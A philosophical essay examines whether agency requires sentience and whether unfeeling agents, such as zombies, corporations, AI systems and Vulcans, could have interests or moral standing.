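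### From unaware episodes to unfeeling agents

People can adjust their grip to a coin they can't name, and the patient D.F. could turn a card to fit a slot whose angle she couldn't report. Delon and colleagues conclude from findings like these that agency doesn't require sentience. That follows only if an ability that sometimes works without awareness never depends on experience.

The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that experience is sometimes unnecessary for action to saying that it is never necessary. An office can keep working when any one employee takes a day off, but it still needs staff. Colleagues cover for the absent employee, who may have trained them or left instructions. Similarly, D.F. had decided to post the card, and the people squeezing for coins had understood the rules. Experience may have supplied the goal or helped them acquire the skill, even if it contributed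 nothing to the movement. Experiments on ordinary people can't settle the question, because the participant would have to be someone who had never been conscious.

Semler argues mainly from what beliefs, desires and intentions are, and less from episodes in which people are unaware. In one example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country. The belief leads her to take her passport when she goes to Zurich, but holding it doesn't feel like anything. In another, Ambre intends to raise her arm. The arm may feel heavy, but that feeling isn't the intention. The most popular theories define a belief by what it represents, by the behaviour that goes with it, or by its causes and effects. On these theories, Kaitlyn's experiences aren't part of what makes her belief a belief, so it seems that a being with no experiences could have the same belief.

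This is a better argument than the one from unaware episodes, because it gives a reason to think that the rest of Kaitlyn's mind doesn't matter. Searle would reply that her belief is mental only because it could become conscious, which returns the disagreement to the earlier question of whether wanting has to be felt.

Semler's main subject is moral agency, which also requires moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and an understanding of why some acts are wrong. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, though it need not have felt every kind. Semler answers that people understand many things they have never felt. For example, we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we can't imagine what its suffering is like. But everyone who knows this about octopuses has felt pain. Semler admits that no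 existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that it is partly speculative to claim one could.

Semler also argues that the burden of proof is on people who think consciousness is necessary for moral agency, and that they should explain what it adds. That is a fair demand of someone who claims that an unfeeling moral agent is impossible. Someone who merely doubts that one is possible can point out that every known moral agent is conscious. But all known moral agents are also human, so we can learn little from them about what other kinds of being would need.

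### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that has no experiences but otherwise matches a conscious human. Semler's zombie functions exactly as a conscious human does. When it touches a hot stove, it screams and pulls its hand away but feels no pain. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires the zombie to be physically identical to a conscious person.

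If we can coherently conceive of a zombie, and it would count as an agent, then "insentient agent" is not a contradiction, so sentience is not conceptually necessary for agency. The example leaves open whether sentience is biologically necessary. Even David Chalmers, the philosopher who has done most to develop the zombie example, thinks that the laws of nature in our world connect experience with brains like ours.

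One could resist the example by accepting that zombies are conceivable but denying that they are possible. Many physicalists think that consciousness is identical to some physical or functional property, although only science could tell us which. Mogensen compares this with ancestry. You can imagine having had different parents, but on a widely held view nobody with different parents could have been you.

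Some theories of consciousness would make a functional zombie impossible. According to global workspace theories, a mental content is conscious when it is available to many specialised systems in the mind at once. An agent that considers all its reasons together may need this arrangement, in which case these theories imply that it is conscious. Mogensen finds this suggestion plausible but not certain, because such an agent needs a unified point of view but its mind might not consist of specialised systems.

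Someone can also accept that zombies are possible and deny that they are agents. A zombie takes an umbrella when it rains, but if thoughts get their content from experience, it doesn't believe that it is raining or want to stay dry. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. Semler then asks what more we could require before holding it responsible. The example is persuasive, but it assumes that the zombie's words and movements express thoughts, and anyone who thinks that content comes from experience will deny this.

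### Corporations

Corporations may be real examples of agents that have no experiences. We say that a company wants to enter a market or believes that a rival is in trouble, and Adam Arico and colleagues reported evidence in 2014 that people mean such statements literally. A company would be such an agent if it really had beliefs and desires of its own and there were nothing it is like to be a company.

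But a company's conscious members do its work, so someone who thinks agency requires sentience can say that the company pursues goals only because its members do. The example shows at most that an agent can lack experiences of its own if its members have them.

Suppose a company gradually replaced its staff and directors with software until nobody conscious took part. If it continued to trade and revise its plans as before, its agency would not have depended on conscious members. But it would be a machine, and anyone who doubts that machines can be agents would doubt that the company was still an agent.

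### Machines

A machine that pursued goals and felt nothing would be the most useful of the three examples, because it would actually exist and would have no conscious parts. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, report that AI development and use increasingly depend on systems that can act on the world, and on or with other agents.

Butlin (2023) argues that even simple systems that learn from reward meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that compare the consequences of different actions before choosing can act for reasons. Semler's claim is about a robot that doesn't exist yet, one with every ability that moral agency requires except consciousness.

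Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems are genuine agents. An agent, in their view, interacts with its surroundings, acts without constant direction and changes its behaviour through experience. A bacterium does this to survive. AI systems, they argue, pursue only the objectives people have programmed into them, so they only appear to have goals. They add that large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, don't learn from what happens while people are using them.

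That last criticism doesn't apply to every AI system. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) describes MuZero, a program that can learn how a game works and use that knowledge to plan its moves, and Adaptive Agent, which quickly learned unfamiliar tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world.

The objection about programmed objectives is also hard to apply consistently. Natural selection gave bacteria their tendency to pursue food, much as programmers give a machine its objective. Formosa and colleagues could answer that food is good for a bacterium, whereas winning at chess doesn't benefit a chess program. But then what the machine lacks is self-maintenance, which Barandiaran's account of agency requires, and having feelings would bring it no closer to agency.

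They also compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. Such people may lack autonomy, but they still want things and act to get them. The comparison is therefore better support for the view that current machines lack autonomy than for the view that they lack agency.

None of this supports the claim that agency requires sentience. Formosa and colleagues believe that a bacterium has basic agency without consciousness, and they accept that a future machine might too. They disagree with Butlin about what agency requires, but neither side lists feeling as a requirement.

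*Transforming Agency* (2024) likewise denies that large language models are autonomous agents. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, question whether agency is purely a property of an individual system. If it isn't, part of what looks like a machine's agency may belong to the people who build and direct it, and the machine would have the same weakness as an example as the corporation.

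Defenders of sentience can deny that a machine has real desires, for the same reasons they give about zombies. They can also accept that it is an agent but doubt that it feels nothing. Long and colleagues think there is a realistic possibility that AI systems will soon be conscious, partly because some abilities that theories associate with consciousness, such as modelling one's own thinking, help with making decisions. So the better a machine is at pursuing goals, the less sure we may be that it has no experiences.

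A further objection applies to animals as well as machines. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a method that attributes the goal of eating cheese to a mouse to the extent that assuming this goal predicts how the mouse moves through a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese may look the same as one wandering at random. If there is cheese and the mouse goes to it, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. They conclude that the method shows only how well a particular model fits the mouse's behaviour.

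Further tests can answer some of these questions. If the mouse runs just as eagerly to a cracker, it wasn't after cheese in particular. Some uncertainty about its goals will always remain, but we are also uncertain about other people's goals and don't usually conclude that they have none.

Looking inside a system may not settle the matter either. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to identify, from a language model's internal activity, which unchosen routes would have led onward. In one carefully controlled condition, the method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion notes that this doesn't show the model failed to represent those routes.

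The objection also matters morally. A pain exists whether or not anyone describes it. But if an unfeeling being has goals only under our description of it, then things can go wrong for it only under that description too.

### Whether an unfeeling being can have interests

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, and it is a welfare subject if its life can go better or worse for it. Delon, in *Agential value*, rejects what he calls sentientism, the view that all and only sentient beings have moral standing. His argument, which he bases partly on Kagan's work, runs roughly as follows:

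1. Agents have goals, and events can thwart them.
2. It is bad for an agent when something thwarts its goals, whether or not the agent feels anything.
3. So agents have interests.
4. Any being with interests has moral standing.
5. So agents have moral standing, whether or not they are sentient.

Delon adds that some uses of agency, such as exploring, playing and making decisions, may also be good in themselves for the agent. If he is right, we don't need to know whether ants and other arthropods feel anything before taking their interests into account.

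The claim that thwarting a goal is bad for the agent comes from theories on which people are better off when they get what they want, even if they feel no satisfaction. Long and colleagues note that some philosophers use this idea to explain how we can harm the dead. If an author wanted her letters burned and her executor publishes them, this may be bad for her although she will never know. But the author was once conscious, so her case doesn't show that thwarting the goals of something that was never conscious would be bad for it.

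Some people accept that unfeeling agents have interests but deny that those interests count morally. Delon and colleagues report that Carruthers took this position on invertebrates in 2007, holding that we can thwart their interests but that they have no moral claims on us.

Kagan supports the opposite view with a story. Scientists discover a planet of robots that make art, have friends and raise families but, according to our best theory, have no experiences. You capture a small one and are about to cut it open when its mother runs up, begs you to stop and says angrily that you have no right to treat her child as a mere thing. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to continue.

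The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues in *Dale Jamieson on sentience and "agency"* (2022) that agency requires sentience. He says that to act deliberately is to do something because you feel like it, not because something pushed you. He also concludes that only sentience matters for moral consideration, and he finds it grotesque to theorise about insentient agents while people are inflicting horrors on animals that undeniably feel.

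Harnad's definition doesn't establish that wanting has to feel like anything, though it sounds natural because "I feel like it" is an ordinary way of saying "I want to". His complaint about priorities is more convincing. An animal that is almost certainly suffering has a better claim to our limited time and sympathy than something that may only have goals. That is a good reason to help the animal first, but the other being may still have a claim.

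Delon and Kagan's argument may also count too many things as capable of being harmed. Competitors regularly thwart a company's goals, so the argument would imply that they harm the company itself and not only its owners and staff. Yet, as Mogensen remarks, "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung." Kagan requires an agent to have preferences about itself, but a company that aims to survive seems to meet this condition.

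Very simple systems might count too, since a program that learns to play noughts and crosses has a goal in some minimal sense. Long and colleagues set such programs aside and discuss "robust agency", which requires at least acting on beliefs, desires and intentions. This requirement excludes the game-playing program but not necessarily the company. More sophisticated agents can also endorse or reject their own desires and judge whether those desires are justified.

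The philosopher Andrew Lee offers a way to exclude both. Getting what it wants might improve a being's life only if that life can go well or badly, and perhaps only a conscious being's life can. Mogensen worries that views like this resemble a prejudice, because the same event would matter when it happens to one being but not to another.

But not every such difference is a prejudice. Kicking a ball into a net changes the score during a match but not during the warm-up, and the rules of the game explain why. People who agree with Lee need to explain why consciousness should make a similar difference. The most natural explanation is that an unconscious being has no point of view from which anything could be good or bad. Delon replies that an unfeeling agent can still be what he calls a site of valence. Whether that is enough for a point of view depends on whether valence has to be felt.

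### Emotion without feeling

Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong to cut up Kagan's robot child, but he doesn't think this is because the child is an agent. Our reaction comes from the child's protests and the mother's pleas. Companies also have goals, but they don't have emotions. Mogensen thinks that only attitudinal desires count towards welfare, and that these require affect, though it need not be felt. On his view, an agent with no experiences can therefore be a welfare subject, but only if it has emotions or similar states.

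We can test this diagnosis by changing the story so that the mother calmly says her plans include the child's survival and asks you to put the knife down. It seems less obvious that you should, though it may still seem wrong to go on. That gives Mogensen some support. But it is hard to picture a mother pleading desperately without picturing her feeling desperate. Mogensen acknowledges this difficulty and gives our reaction to the story only limited weight.

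A simpler view is that only felt emotions matter. If the hidden faces produced unfelt emotions in thirsty students, those emotions hardly seem to have made the students' lives better or worse. Mogensen replies that the emotions may have been too weak for us to notice any difference they made. A stronger emotion, such as intense fear, would be a better test, but no documented experiment has induced unconscious fear of that strength in people.

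Suppose, though, that you learned that part of your brain had been in unfelt terror throughout a dreamless night, with no after-effects. You would seem to have little reason to think the night had gone badly for you. Mogensen could reply that the terror belonged to a part of your brain and not to you, whereas the robot's fear guides everything it does. That difference is real, but the example still suggests that we mind our own terror mostly because of how it feels.

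His view might also exclude much software. Many theories of emotion, like Prinz's, require a creature to register changes in its body. On these theories, a program without a body might have no emotions even if it were conscious. Mogensen suspects that these theories may describe how emotions arise in animals but not what every emotion requires.

### Vulcans and autonomy

Zombies have no experiences at all. Chalmers has also described philosophical Vulcans, which he named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. Vulcans are conscious and have a rich mental life, with serious intellectual and moral goals, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. So they are not sentient in the narrow sense.

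Chalmers asks whether it would be acceptable to kill any number of Vulcans to give a sentient creature a small benefit. In Mogensen's version, the benefit is a huckleberry for a hamster. Both think the killing would be wrong, and it is hard to disagree.

The Vulcan example is good evidence that moral standing doesn't require pleasure or pain, and Delon uses it in his argument against sentientism. It gives much less support to the claim that a being with no experiences could have moral standing. Chalmers thinks Vulcans matter because they are conscious. He also thinks it is at least reasonable to believe that killing zombies for a trivial benefit would be permissible.

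Mogensen doubts that consciousness alone explains why Vulcans matter. He imagines an animal attached to the seabed whose only experience is a low, unchanging tone. It isn't clear that this animal matters more than an unconscious organism beside it, and if it does, the difference is surely small. He thinks Vulcans matter because they are autonomous, meaning they govern their own lives by reasoning about what to do.

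Mogensen describes an agent called Artemis, who forms reasonably accurate judgements about the facts and about what is worth doing, and acts on them. Nobody has manipulated her into holding her values. She has no emotions or other affective states, so on Mogensen's account of welfare nothing can benefit or harm her, but he argues that we could still wrong her.

His argument begins with the duties we owe each other. Suppose you secretly add a little meat to your vegan housemate's lentil stew because you think she needs the protein. You wrong her even if the protein does her good, because how she lives is her decision. Similarly, killing someone against their will generally seems no less wrong if they are old or unhappy and would lose less by dying. If these duties come from respect for autonomy and not from concern for welfare, they should also protect an agent that has no welfare.

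This is a plausible explanation of the duties, but every autonomous being we have dealt with also has feelings. Our judgement about the housemate may depend partly on how betrayed she would feel if she found out about the meat, even if she never does, whereas Artemis would not feel betrayed.

The argument also leaves open whether autonomy is possible without experience. Artemis could be a Vulcan. Mogensen's description of her doesn't mention consciousness, but he thinks autonomy may require it. When you see snow in the garden, your belief that it has snowed is justified partly by how the garden looks to you. A blindsight patient who correctly guesses that an object is there doesn't seem to have the same justification for believing it. If beliefs based on perception need this kind of support from experience, an agent without experience could hardly be rational enough to govern itself.

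One reply is that blindsight patients lack justification because they don't know how reliable their guesses are. A patient who learned that her guesses were right 95% of the time would have good reason to trust them. But she would learn this from other experiences, such as hearing the results. Whether a being with no experiences could have good reason to trust its guesses depends on whether a reliable process can justify beliefs by itself, which philosophers dispute.

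Formosa and colleagues suggest that a being must be able to consciously register that something has promoted or frustrated its interests before we can have duties to it. A Vulcan can do this but a zombie can't. One odd consequence is that an unconscious machine capable of moral reasoning might have duties to us while we had none to it. Semler also leaves this possibility open.

How we should treat an unfeeling agent depends on whether we can harm it or only wrong it. Mogensen points out that someone who wants money to give to their church doesn't have the same claim on our help as someone who needs money for food, even if the church matters more to them than eating. If Artemis has autonomy but no welfare, we should not interfere with her projects, but we would not have the same duty to help her complete them.
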